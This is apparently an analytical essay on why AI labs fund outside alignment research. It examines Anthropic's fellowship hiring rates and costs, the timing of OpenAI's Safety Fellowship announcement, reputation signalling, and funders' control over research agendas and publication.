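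Some alignment researchers doubt that even the best of this work helps with the central problem. They think results from today's models, especially models deliberately made to misbehave, will not carry over to systems much more intelligent than people. Such papers may persuade the public or policymakers that the risk is real without bringing anyone closer to a solution. Others reply that a concrete experiment can convince people who would never follow the abstract argument, and that it shows other scientists where to start. The objection has some force against subliminal learning, where the evidence comes from current models and the mathematics covers only small changes, but less against Petri, which developers need for the models they are releasing now.

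Publication counts also favour short experimental projects. A fellow with four months and a mentor's project idea can run a set of experiments and write them up. Few people could develop a new theory of alignment in that time, and a program that judged itself by its publication rate would have little reason to let them try. OpenAI bases its case for outside funding on this slower, more speculative work. The Alignment Project's first 60 grants are the most direct attempt to pay for it, and at the end of 2026 they had been running for less than a year.

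## The case that the programs are recruiting pipelines

On the recruiting view, a fellowship is a months-long paid job trial. A mentor sees how a fellow chooses between two unpromising experiments and responds when an exciting result turns out to be a bug. These things are hard to learn from an interview, which lasts a few hours and usually involves a problem with a known answer. By the end, the fellow knows the lab's methods and some of its staff, and a job there is an easy next step.

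Employers in the field say they want this kind of evidence. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the independent training program MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said they learned most about a candidate from having worked with the person or from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, and less from job interviews, credentials and even publications. They had little use for ordinary academic references because, they said, professors praise all their students. The conclusion favours MATS Research, whose own program is a fellowship, and the findings are presented as impressions from interviews, without statistics.

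These employers are short of managers more than money. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size every year and that he believed one person there had 18 direct reports. A manager with that many reports can't take on someone who needs constant help, and a CV seldom shows who will need it.

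Anthropic is open about its interest in hiring fellows. In its January 2026 posting for security fellows, it describes a good candidate as someone who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It doesn't guarantee offers, but says strong performance may show that a fellow would fit in at the company. Anthropic also calls Constellation its recruiting partner and, on the application page for safety fellows, an "official hiring partner". OpenAI says its Safety Fellowship should "develop the next generation of talent", but its announcement doesn't mention jobs at the company.

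The fellowship is an incomplete job trial. Fellows at both companies work mainly with public tools, so their mentors don't see how they would cope with the lab's own code. According to MATS Research, that ability matters a great deal in jobs that turn safety research into products, which labs usually fill from their existing engineers. Some of the people it interviewed also thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Anthropic shortened its fellowship from six months to four, so it can see more people each year but learns less about each of them.

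### How many fellows Anthropic hires

The conversion rate is the share of fellows who are later hired by the lab that funded them. Anthropic has published several figures that look like conversion rates, but they measure different things.

| Published figure | What it counts | Out of whom | What Anthropic leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | Fellows who joined Anthropic | The first cohort | The exact size of the cohort |
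| Over 40% | Fellows who received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts", early 2026 | Which cohorts, and how many fellows accepted |
| 25–50% | Fellows who received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts", mid-2026 | Why it gives a range |
| Over 35% | Fellows who joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | "Past cohorts", autumn 2026 | The number of fellows, and any hires outside safety |

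The first cohort had only 10 to 15 places, so five to seven hires would have been enough to pass 40%. The security posting used the same percentage for offers when the program was less than a year old, so most of the evidence for that figure must have come from the first cohort.

By June 2026, Anthropic was giving a range instead of a single figure. In its posting for a new reinforcement learning track, it told applicants that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer. The most likely explanation is that the rate varied by cohort, with one cohort near each end of the range. If so, at least one later cohort had a much lower rate than the first, perhaps because the program had grown faster than the number of vacancies.

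In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work on AI safety. This is the latest figure and the most useful, because it counts people who took jobs. It is roughly consistent with the earlier figures: if 40% of fellows received offers and seven in eight accepted, 35% would have joined. The overall conversion rate could be higher, since the figure excludes any fellows who joined teams outside safety.

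Nobody outside Anthropic can convert the percentage into a number of people, because some of the more than 200 fellows may still have been in the program when the company did its count. If "past cohorts" covers all 200, more than 70 fellows joined. If only 120 had finished, for example, the number is a little over 42. Anthropic also hasn't said how many fellows turned down an offer, how many went to rival labs, or how many of its hires have stayed.

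### What a hire costs

A safety fellow costs Anthropic roughly $125,000 in stipend and computing over four months. If 35% of fellows join the company, Anthropic spends about $360,000 per hire. That figure would be about $500,000 if 25% joined and about $250,000 if 50% did. A later posting listed the same stipend and computing budget when the jobs site WFH.team checked its copy in October 2026.

This sum leaves out several costs, including benefits, shared workspaces, administration and whatever Anthropic pays Constellation. The largest omission is probably mentors' time. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, competes for similar people, so its salaries can be used to roughly estimate the cost of that time. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting lists a salary of $250,000 to $450,000 a year. If a mentor earns the top of that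 range and spends four hours a week with each fellow for 17 weeks, the time costs about $15,000 per fellow and $44,000 per hire. Mentors at a frontier lab may well earn more.

However, the sum counts all the spending as a recruitment cost and gives no value to the fellows' research. Fellows may also spend less than their full computing budgets. When they spend the money on Claude, Anthropic's real cost is lower than the price because it is paying itself.

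Spending $360,000 is an expensive way to find staff. METR offers a $21,000 bonus to anyone who refers a successful candidate for the job above. Recruitment agencies commonly charge between a fifth and a third of a new employee's first-year salary, which would be $90,000 to $150,000 at the top of METR's range. But an agency only introduces a candidate, and the employer then pays a full salary while it finds out whether the person is any good.

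The programs look inexpensive compared with what labs pay established researchers. Built In reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for a few of them, and even then they may not stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies hiring from one small pool and finding it almost as hard to keep researchers as to attract them. Its main example is Lilian Weng, who was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded. Most fellows can't replace a researcher of that standing, but a lab that trains 200 newcomers may find a few who eventually could, and find them before its rivals have heard of them.

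Still, a company that wanted only to screen candidates could do it for much less. Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce little research. Four weeks of Anthropic's stipend without a computing budget costs $15,400. At the same 35% hiring rate, each hire would cost $44,000. The rate would probably be lower with less selective admission, but even at 10% each hire would cost $154,000. Anthropic pays for three more months and a large computing budget, which makes sense only if it also wants the research.

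A lab can even assess potential hires without paying their stipends. Anthropic researchers also mentor fellows at MATS, where philanthropic donors cover much of the cost. Those mentors work closely with promising researchers for months, although MATS handles part of the selection and staff from other labs mentor in the same program.

Reports say that OpenAI's Safety Fellowship matched Anthropic's pay. If true, this would suggest that the two companies were bidding for the same people. But OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the stipend, so it doesn't support the reports.

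OpenAI also has a separate program, the OpenAI Residency, that looks more like recruitment. Granted AI, a grants database, describes it as six months alongside the company's research teams for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience. The listed pay is $210,000. If that is an annual rate, it is close to the annual equivalent of Anthropic's weekly stipend, $200,000. Because the residency already brings people into OpenAI's teams, the company has less need to use an outside safety fellowship to try out potential hires.

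### Programs that make poor recruiting tools

Recruiting explains little about the programs other than the fellowships. A professor with a Superalignment Fast Grant already had a job and little regular contact with OpenAI. Some of the money supported graduate students, who might apply to OpenAI later, but the company would have learned more about them from an internship.

Recruiting is an even weaker explanation for pooled funds. A company looking for staff would be unlikely to give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, where the UK AI Security Institute chooses the grantees.

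Small grants of computing credits give a lab almost no information about the recipients. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of credits, valid for a year, and particularly encourages early-stage researchers with little money or institutional support to apply. OpenAI has a commercial motive, since researchers who learn to use its models may become customers, but the program involves very little recruiting.

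Even at Anthropic, only slightly more than 35% of fellows join the company. That rate is compatible with recruiting, since an employer may be content to reject two candidates for every one it hires. But Anthropic says it has also helped many of the other fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, which a lab that cared only about its own staffing would have no reason to do.

The visa rules also fit poorly with a recruiting purpose. Anthropic sponsors visas for many full-time employees but not for fellows, so the program excludes foreign researchers whom the company could hire directly. The reason may be purely practical, since a visa for a four-month placement outside the company would be hard to arrange.

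### The spread beyond safety

The best evidence for the recruiting view is that Anthropic extended the fellowship format to teams across the company in 2026, citing the success of the safety program. The stated purpose also changed. In its March posting for the safety program, Anthropic said the program existed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent. In the reinforcement learning posting, the stated aim was to "foster AI research and engineering talent", with no mention of safety.

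Some of the new projects are plainly meant to improve Anthropic's products. Reinforcement learning fellows may build "environments", which are automatically scored practice tasks that a model attempts many times during training. According to the posting, some of these should make Claude more capable in the fellow's field, while others are for safety-related tasks. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning* gives examples from the systems track, such as simulating AI chip workloads and adapting an open-source project to run on different chips. Work like this can help safety researchers, and one suggested project is infrastructure for other fellows, but such work also helps everyone else who trains models.

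For a time, Anthropic considered every applicant for every track by default, although it asked for their preferences, according to its reinforcement learning posting. A person who applied to study interpretability might therefore have received an offer to work on Claude's capabilities. Anthropic said it was trying to separate the applications, and by October it was advertising systems and reinforcement learning in a separate posting, which listed a workspace in San Francisco and did not mention Constellation. Constellation had already limited its support to fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supported those on capabilities projects.

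In the posting for the new tracks, Anthropic still seeks applicants who want a full-time job there and advertises that 25–50% of earlier fellows received offers. USC Viterbi aimed its notice about the program at students about to graduate, much as a university careers office would for any employer's graduate scheme.

The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship is mostly product research. It doesn't look like much of a recruiting scheme either, because Anthropic engages the fellows through an outside employer, doesn't ask whether they want a permanent job, and doesn't say how many get offers.

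All this is good evidence that Anthropic now values fellowships as a way to hire, but weaker evidence about why the safety fellowship began. In late 2024 the company planned one small cohort and had not committed to a second. It may have started the program to get more safety research done, found that it also worked well for hiring, and so offered it to other teams. Recruiting could have been a motive from the start, but the later tracks can't show that.

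### Do the labs drain the field?

If fellowships help labs hire, they may make hiring harder for other organisations. Critics argue that labs draw capable people away from universities, nonprofits and government, which then have fewer people able to check the labs' work. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, writes that judging labs' safety arguments requires staff who might otherwise work at those labs, so METR has to "compete with labs directly for talent". METR therefore advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which its donors are willing to fund. A university department or a government body on a civil-service pay scale usually can't match those salaries.

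The same gap exists in stipends, at an earlier stage. The Astra Fellowship, which Constellation runs itself, pays about $8,000 a month, according to the forum post *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd*. Anthropic's safety fellows get almost $17,000 a month. Someone with offers from both would need a strong reason to choose Astra.

The shortage of supervisors makes the loss worse. When a researcher leaves a nonprofit, it loses their work and the training they could have given two or three juniors. MATS Research found that the shortage of senior people, more than a lack of funding, kept organisations from taking on promising newcomers.

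Defenders of the programs reply that labs are adding to the supply of researchers. Anthropic designed its fellowship for engineers and scientists from outside the field, and METR loses nothing when the fellowship takes a physicist who would otherwise have gone into finance. Its mentors are also among the field's few senior people, and without the fellowship they would give most of their time to colleagues. Applicants are plentiful too. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, so another program can take hundreds of people and still leave many for others.

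Both sides can be right about different people. There are far more beginners than places for them, but too few researchers who can run a project alone to fill the available jobs. Kidd similarly said that hiring managers have money and vacancies but can't find enough people who meet their standard. A fellowship adds to the supply of skilled researchers by training beginners, and a lab that then hires the best of them takes back some of that supply.

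Settling the dispute requires knowing what fellows would have done without the fellowship. Suppose 35 of 100 fellows join the lab, and half of those would otherwise have done safety work at a university, nonprofit or government body. These outside organisations lose 17 or 18 people. Now suppose 30 of the remaining fellows take safety jobs outside the labs. The outside organisations gain people overall only if at least 18 of those 30 would not have entered the field without the fellowship. If only a tenth of the lab's hires had been heading for outside safety work, four such newcomers would be enough.

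Anthropic could supply most of these numbers by asking applicants about their other plans and checking fellows' jobs a year after they finish. It has published only the share of fellows who joined the company. The critics have no better data. They can point to safety researchers who moved to Anthropic from nonprofits and universities, but those were senior researchers changing employers, and their moves are weak evidence about newcomers on a fellowship.

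### Where alumni of independent programs go

MATS and Astra train similar people without belonging to a lab, so their alumni offer a partial comparison. In the call for its ninth program, MATS reported that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort had full-time safety jobs.

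Neither program says how many of these people work at frontier labs. MATS says more than 200 of its alumni work at employers that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other nonprofits. Astra's list of employers is similarly mixed. These descriptions would be accurate whether one in ten alumni went to labs or nine in ten.

The frontier lab employment figures from a MATS alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 are too unreliable to use. In an analysis of 106 responses, the share classed as working at a frontier lab ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts. But in most cohorts at least 90% are also classed as working at an AI safety organisation, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The respondents also chose to take part, which favours those whose careers have gone well.

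The same survey offers better evidence on why fellowships lead to jobs. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, more than any other benefit. They mentioned a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. An independent program therefore also works largely by giving employers a reason to trust its fellows. MATS has at times introduced its fellows to labs directly. During a 2024 extension in London, it arranged a visit to Google DeepMind, where fellows could meet safety researchers and pitch their projects. Constellation's supporters advertise Astra as a pipeline into full-time safety work, so the pipeline criticism does not apply only to the labs.

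The independent programs seem to lead more often to new organisations. About 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that is still active, such as Apollo Research. Anthropic reports no such figure for its fellows. Its program may be less likely to produce founders, since mentors pitch the projects and a good fellow can expect a job offer afterwards. MATS Research found that employers mostly want people who can run experiments on an existing research agenda, but it suggested the field may gain more from people who start new agendas.

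In August 2026, MATS announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own ambitious agendas. By then it had trained more than 630 people, about three times as many as Anthropic had, though over a longer period. The residency lets experienced alumni continue their research without joining a lab.

Program alumni who join a lab may not keep working on safety. Anthropic's figure of over 35% describes the work fellows were hired to do, and people change teams. MATS found three alumni who had finished before the winter of 2023–24 and said they were working on AI capabilities. One was at a start-up incubator. The other two were at Anthropic and described their work as pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though one of them combined it with alignment. The count is small and includes only people who answered the survey. Anthropic has published nothing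 similar about its own former fellows.

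## The case that the programs are spending on reputation

Recruiting can't explain why OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund whose grantees it doesn't choose and may never meet. Critics' simpler explanation is that the money buys a reputation for caring about safety. They point out that the sums are tiny for companies this size, while the announcements are prominent. They also suspect that a company can point to outside grants when people ask why it hasn't done something harder, such as delaying a product or giving its own safety staff more computing power.

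OpenAI's announcement of the $7.5 million grant is an example of the publicity that bothers critics. OpenAI wrote that its money was helping to turn the Alignment Project into one of the biggest funds for alignment work outside the labs, but other donors supplied about four-fifths of the fund.

A reputation for safety is worth money to a lab, partly because many of the researchers it wants to employ care about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, calling that effort "a pretty effective retention tool". Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 on its fellowship for each fellow it hires. At that price, a $7.5 million grant would pay for itself if it attracted or kept 21 researchers. Spending on reputation is therefore hard to separate completely from spending on recruiting.

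### When spending shows commitment

The economic theory of costly signalling holds that an action reveals a quality in someone only if people without that quality would find it too difficult or expensive to copy. Michael Spence developed the theory in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees.

Suppose two labs look identical from outside, but only one values alignment research for its own sake. A safety program costs *c* and earns either lab a reputation worth *R*. The committed lab also gets a benefit *v* from the research itself. The uncommitted lab will pay whenever *c* is less than *R*, and the committed lab whenever *c* is less than *R* + *v*. Outsiders can tell them apart only if the cost falls between *R* and *R* + *v*. For example, if *R* is $50 million and *v* is $100 million, both labs will pay for a $7.5 million program, but only the committed lab will pay for a $120 million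 one.

A lab with a cheap program isn't necessarily insincere. Both labs in the example would pay $7.5 million, so the payment shouldn't change an observer's view of whether a lab is sincere.

A lab can also show commitment by giving up something other than money, such as computing power, time or political support. When OpenAI published proposals for AI policy in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called them a cynical communications exercise and urged the company to "take costly actions to prove me wrong". Zvi wrote that he would believe OpenAI meant its proposals if it spent enough money and political capital on them to risk antagonising people such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

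In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the computing it had secured so far to its new Superalignment team. The New Yorker later estimated that this was potentially worth more than $1 billion, or over 130 times the Alignment Project grant. A company with little interest in alignment would have found the pledge very expensive to copy, but only if it had to deliver the computing. Fortune (2024), citing sources familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never got what was promised. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's total computing. OpenAI disputes the related claim that it kept better hardware for profitable work.

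Even that fraction was probably worth more than the grant. If all the percentages refer to the same stock of computing, and 20% was worth $1 billion, then 1–2% was worth $50 million to $100 million. The true figure may be lower, because one researcher said most of the team's share was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. But a grant is a better signal in one respect, because the recipient can verify it. The UK AI Security Institute knows whether OpenAI's $7.5 million arrived, whereas outsiders had to rely on anonymous staff to learn what happened to the computing.

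### The announcement of 6 April 2026

The critics' most striking example is the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. On 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team and its AGI-readiness team, which prepared for AI as capable as people in every area. They also found that OpenAI's US tax filings no longer listed safety among its most significant activities. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning work to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster, a company representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing."

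OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 pm the same day, a few hours after the article appeared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Farrow pointed out the timing on social media. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims, and it included no explanation from the company for the timing. OpenAI had disputed some of the claims when the reporters asked about them before publication.

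OpenAI must have started work on the fellowship before that morning, probably weeks and possibly months earlier. It published the fellowship with start and end dates, a list of priority areas and a working application form. Constellation had agreed to provide desks in Berkeley and an email address for applicants' questions. Someone also had to approve a budget and find researchers willing to act as mentors.

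The date of the announcement was much easier to change. Applicants had 27 days to apply, OpenAI had another 12 weeks to choose among them, and successful applicants then had seven weeks before the start, so announcing a week later would have caused little trouble. OpenAI also knew an investigation was coming, since the reporters had interviewed Altman, though it may not have known the publication date. It released its policy proposals on 6 April as well, which could mean that it was trying to change the subject, or only that it had already planned both announcements for that day. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the company, writes in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that Altman often responds to trouble by trying "to change the narrative with hype", but this is a judgement about Altman's habits and not evidence about the fellowship.

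A rough calculation shows how much the timing should count. Suppose OpenAI could have made the announcement on any of 20 working days, so the chance of it falling on the day of the article by accident was one in 20. Suppose also that if the company wanted to counter the article, the chance of it choosing that day was one in two, which is ten times as high. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would time the announcement this way should now put it at about 53%. But critics would probably have been just as suspicious of an announcement a day or two before or after the article. If any of those five days would have looked equally bad, the chance of an accident rises to one in four, and the estimate falls to about 18%.

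Even if OpenAI timed the announcement deliberately, that would also show less than critics suggest. A company can create a program because it wants the research and still announce it on the day it most needs good news. The timing is some evidence of how OpenAI used the fellowship, but very little evidence of why OpenAI created it.

### Whether outside grants replace internal safety work

The Next Web makes the more serious charge that the fellowship has outsiders study safety from a distance instead of restoring safety teams inside the company. A safety researcher on the staff may be able to test a model before release and argue for a delay, while a fellow with API credits and no internal access works on models that customers already have. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* points out that fellows typically have no authority over product releases,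 and that OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would affect its product decisions.

To support the charge, The Next Web lists three teams that OpenAI closed: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. It describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, which is misleading because the two teams did very different work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that Mission Alignment had seven employees, whom OpenAI moved to other teams. Their job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, whereas Superalignment did technical research.

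An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon replied that the company's alignment team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". Roon wrote that when teams dissolve, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. Roon also said the current team does much the same work as Superalignment did, such as looking for deceptive behaviour and monitoring models' written reasoning. As a member of the team, roon has direct knowledge of it but also an interest in defending it. Roon gave no figures for staff or computing.

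Zvi, who quotes the exchange, accepts that OpenAI does worthwhile alignment work. But he thinks most of it improves current models and isn't a serious plan for superintelligence, and that OpenAI spends less on alignment than even its commercial interests would justify. Altman's comments did little to reassure critics. Tech Brew highlighted his remark to The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

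OpenAI's grant is far too small to replace a large research department. At the salaries METR advertises, $7.5 million would pay 17 to 30 researchers for a year and leave nothing for computing. A grant can more easily replace internal work in public debate, because a politician who asks what OpenAI is doing about safety may accept an outside program as the answer and never ask how much computing the company's own researchers get.

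Comparing a lab's internal alignment staff and computing before and after it starts an outside program would test this charge. The critics would have support if internal resources shrank as outside spending grew, but the charge would fail if both grew. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing those two figures each year. The known facts, three closed teams and one employee's account of a large surviving team, don't establish that outside spending replaced internal work.

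### How large the programs are

The critics' claim about size is much easier to check. OpenAI announced the Alignment Project grant in February 2026. If its annualised revenue was then about $20 billion, roughly the level the company gave for the end of 2025, the grant was 0.0375% of that, or a little over three hours' revenue. The same share of an $80,000 household income would be $30. At $25 billion of revenue the share would be 0.03%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Adding the Safety Fellowship wouldn't change it much either. OpenAI hasn't said how many fellows it is taking, but 20 at Anthropic's cost per fellow would add only $2.5 million.

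The upper estimate for Anthropic's fellowship is $25 million for 200 fellows, assuming that all of them had the current terms for safety fellows and spent their whole computing budgets. From the program's start in March 2025 to late 2026, that averages about $15 million a year. Anthropic gave its annualised revenue as $14 billion when it announced a $30 billion fundraising round in February 2026. At that level, the fellowship cost about 0.11% of revenue, or a little over nine hours' worth. Revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. If it kept growing faster than the fellowship, the share has since fallen.

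Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a lab can afford, because a company can have billions in sales and still lose money. But labs also spend what investors give them, and $25 million is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in that round.

Both companies have made much larger commitments to other causes. Anthropic put an initial $150 million into Claude Corps, which will pay 1,000 early-career workers $85,000 each to spend a year helping American nonprofits use Claude. Those salaries total $85 million, and grants of $10,000 to at least 400 host organisations add $4 million or more. The rest has to cover benefits, training, Claude usage and administration. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the company separately promised $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, starting with research on the problem. Anthropic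 has also joined the Gates Foundation in a four-year, $200 million commitment to health, education and economic mobility, though it doesn't say how the two divide the cost.

The largest gifts go to the Genesis Mission, a US government effort to speed up science with AI. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners in July. By October, 11 technology companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic has pledged $150 million over three years. Google Cloud (2026) announced $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, four times the total for the multi-agent safety call that Google DeepMind is funding with several partners.

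OpenAI has given more to local news than to the Alignment Project. In September 2026 it added $10 million to AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, doubling its support for the program (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

The table compares each commitment with the same company's alignment spending. It uses the estimate of $25 million for all of Anthropic's fellows so far and $7.5 million for OpenAI's grant.

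| Company | Commitment | Amount | Form | Multiple of alignment spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Corps | $150M at first | Salaries, grants, Claude usage | 6 |
| Anthropic | Genesis Mission | $150M over 3 years | AI tools and credits | 6 |
| Anthropic | Workers displaced by AI | $200M | Research first | 8 |
| Anthropic, with the Gates Foundation | Health, education and economic mobility | $200M over 4 years | Grants, credits, technical support | Up to 8 |
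| OpenAI | Lenfest fellowships, second gift | $10M | Half cash, half credits | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | Genesis Mission | $200M | AI tools and credits | 27 |

The multiples exaggerate the difference in real cost, because companies value credits at their own prices. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) offered Genesis researchers up to $10 million of API usage for $2.5 million. If that discounted price is close to what the usage costs OpenAI, its $200 million commitment would cost about $50 million, which is still nearly seven times the Alignment Project grant.

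Credits also bring in business. Scientists who build their work around OpenAI's models may keep paying for them, and nonprofits that spend a year with a Claude Corps fellow may keep paying for Claude. The Alignment Project grant brings in little business this way, because a mathematician can spend the cash on a postdoctoral researcher or a competitor's model. By the logic of costly signalling, a lab shows more commitment when it gives a dollar of cash for alignment than when it gives a dollar of credits for science.

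Anthropic spends about $31,000 a month on each safety fellow and $12,500 on each member of Claude Corps, but Claude Corps costs more in total because it has five times as many people and they stay three times as long. Anthropic might struggle to expand the safety fellowship to that size, since each fellow needs a researcher as a mentor. But a shortage of mentors can't explain the size of OpenAI's grant, which doesn't require any.

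All the ratios support the claim that the labs could easily afford to spend much more on outside alignment research, but they can't show the labs' motives. A sincere donor can give too little, and a company interested only in its image might put most of its money into causes with wider appeal than alignment.

### What a desire for publicity doesn't explain

Defenders of the programs reply that a sum can be trivial for a company and still important to the people who receive it. If the Alignment Project's first 60 projects use up the whole £27 million, they cost £450,000 each on average, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 of them. Few organisations fund this kind of work, so 12 projects are a noticeable addition to the field, and their usefulness doesn't depend on the funder's revenue.

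The research is also useful whatever the motive. The UK AI Security Institute can run Petri on a new model without knowing why Anthropic paid the fellows who worked on it, so a donor's self-interest doesn't make the research worthless. The motive does matter to people who have to plan around the money, such as a university that hires staff with a grant, because it affects whether the company will still be interested after the headlines stop.

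Larger gifts wouldn't answer the objection from Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group. She thinks the public should decide what AI companies owe society, rather than the companies themselves. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told the Associated Press, speaking about Anthropic's philanthropy in general. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in the same article that the company might make choices that seem to conflict with its purely commercial interests, and would be open about them.

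OpenAI's decision to leave selection to a government body is harder for the critics to explain. A company that wanted only publicity could have run its own competition, put its name on the awards and chosen famous professors or projects that would attract attention. OpenAI instead joined a fund with several other donors and had no say in the selection, so some of the money may support research that makes its own methods look bad.

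Giving up control can also be good publicity. A company gets more credit for a gift when nobody can accuse it of picking favourites, and OpenAI said prominently that its money had not influenced the selection process. It could also rely on the Institute's reviewers instead of paying for its own. The arrangement rules out the crudest version of the reputation argument, in which a lab wants control over everything it pays for, but is compatible with a milder version, in which OpenAI wanted the research to happen and also wanted to be seen funding it.

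### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A lab that cares only about its reputation has no reason to keep paying for a program once people stop noticing it, so spending that continues quietly for years is good evidence of another motive. The closest example is OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which reopened with some changes in February 2025. It offers credits for research on responsible deployment and the risks of AI, and has no fixed budget that OpenAI could advertise. But each grant is worth at most $1,000. A larger cash program that a lab rarely mentions would be better evidence. Outsiders could find one by searching the acknowledgements of papers for grants that the lab never announced.

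Published lists of awards are useful mainly because they let other people look for results. They are also easy to produce. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for community nonprofits and named all 163 recipients on the same page. OpenAI has published no such list for its Superalignment Fast Grants.

The list may be missing because OpenAI mainly wanted the publicity of the launch, but neglect is at least as likely an explanation, since OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants within months of the application deadline. A company seeking publicity would presumably also have advertised its successes, and OpenAI could have claimed some credit for the influential paper on safety training that it helped fund.

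Reports on results are more informative than lists, because an honest report can embarrass the funder. Anthropic has arranged for Social Finance, a nonprofit, to lead the measurement of Claude Corps's results. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press that the company would use an evaluation after the first year to decide whether to continue and expand the program. Anthropic has published a few percentages about its research fellows and a selection of their successful projects. A fuller report would list every project, including those that failed.

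OpenAI will have a chance to publish an account of every fellow's project, with the amount spent, when its Safety Fellowship ends on 5 February 2027. The account would cost almost nothing to produce and would attract far less attention than the launch did.

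## Who chooses the questions and what may be published

A full account of each fellow's project would also help outsiders judge how far the labs steer the research they pay for. Agenda control is a funder's power over which questions people study, who studies them and what they may publish. A lab can use this power when it sets topics, selects researchers or decides which models they can work with, and again when they have results to publish.

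### Topics and selection

Anthropic has a lot of control over what its fellows study. Its researchers pitch the projects, and it tells applicants that the questions will be "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities". Fellows can turn down ideas and reshape the one they choose, but they start from questions its staff already wanted to answer. Few newcomers could find a good question of their own and answer it in four months, so the arrangement probably improves the research.

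Anthropic also refers applicants to *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, in which members of its Alignment Science team describe open problems they consider important. They looked for research that people can do today and that AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. The list is a good starting point for a researcher who hopes a lab will adopt a new technique, but someone who wants to help a regulator check a lab's claims, or to work out when a lab should stop building a system, might choose a different one.

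Applicants for the Fast Grants wrote their own proposals, but those who needed the money had good reason to match the directions OpenAI preferred. After awarding the grants, OpenAI mostly left grantees alone, though it said it might pay some multi-year grants annually after a "lightweight review of progress", which would have given it another chance to influence the work. OpenAI also sets the priority areas for its newer Safety Fellowship, but it did not specify in the announcement whether mentors or fellows propose the projects.

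The UK AI Security Institute chooses which projects the Alignment Project funds, and OpenAI has no say. But a government funder can be more demanding than a company. According to the Institute's guidance for grant applicants, its staff work with shortlisted applicants to refine their proposals. Successful applicants must then report against financial and other performance measures and attend regular progress meetings, whereas OpenAI asked Fast Grants recipients for a short email each quarter. Researchers may have less day-to-day freedom with government money, but the Institute does not sell AI models.

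Google DeepMind shares control of the multi-agent call with its partners. The Cooperative AI Foundation says the call was inspired by three papers, one from Google DeepMind and one each from ARIA and the Foundation, neither of which sells AI models. Google DeepMind's paper is about the possibility that very capable AI will first emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single model. ARIA's is about infrastructure that would let AI agents make secure agreements without intermediaries, and the Foundation's is about collusion, conflict and other dangers that appear only when agents interact.

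### Publication terms

OpenAI expected recipients of its Fast Grants to publish. It linked to a template grant agreement, but told applicants that the final terms might differ and that money for universities would generally be a "gift". A gift to a university usually gives the donor no intellectual property rights and no say over publication, while a research contract may give the funder both.

OpenAI also limited overhead to 10% of a university's direct costs. On a grant with $500,000 of direct costs, a university that normally charges 50% would receive $50,000 for overhead instead of $250,000. Thinking Machines Lab pays no overhead and places conditions on publication.

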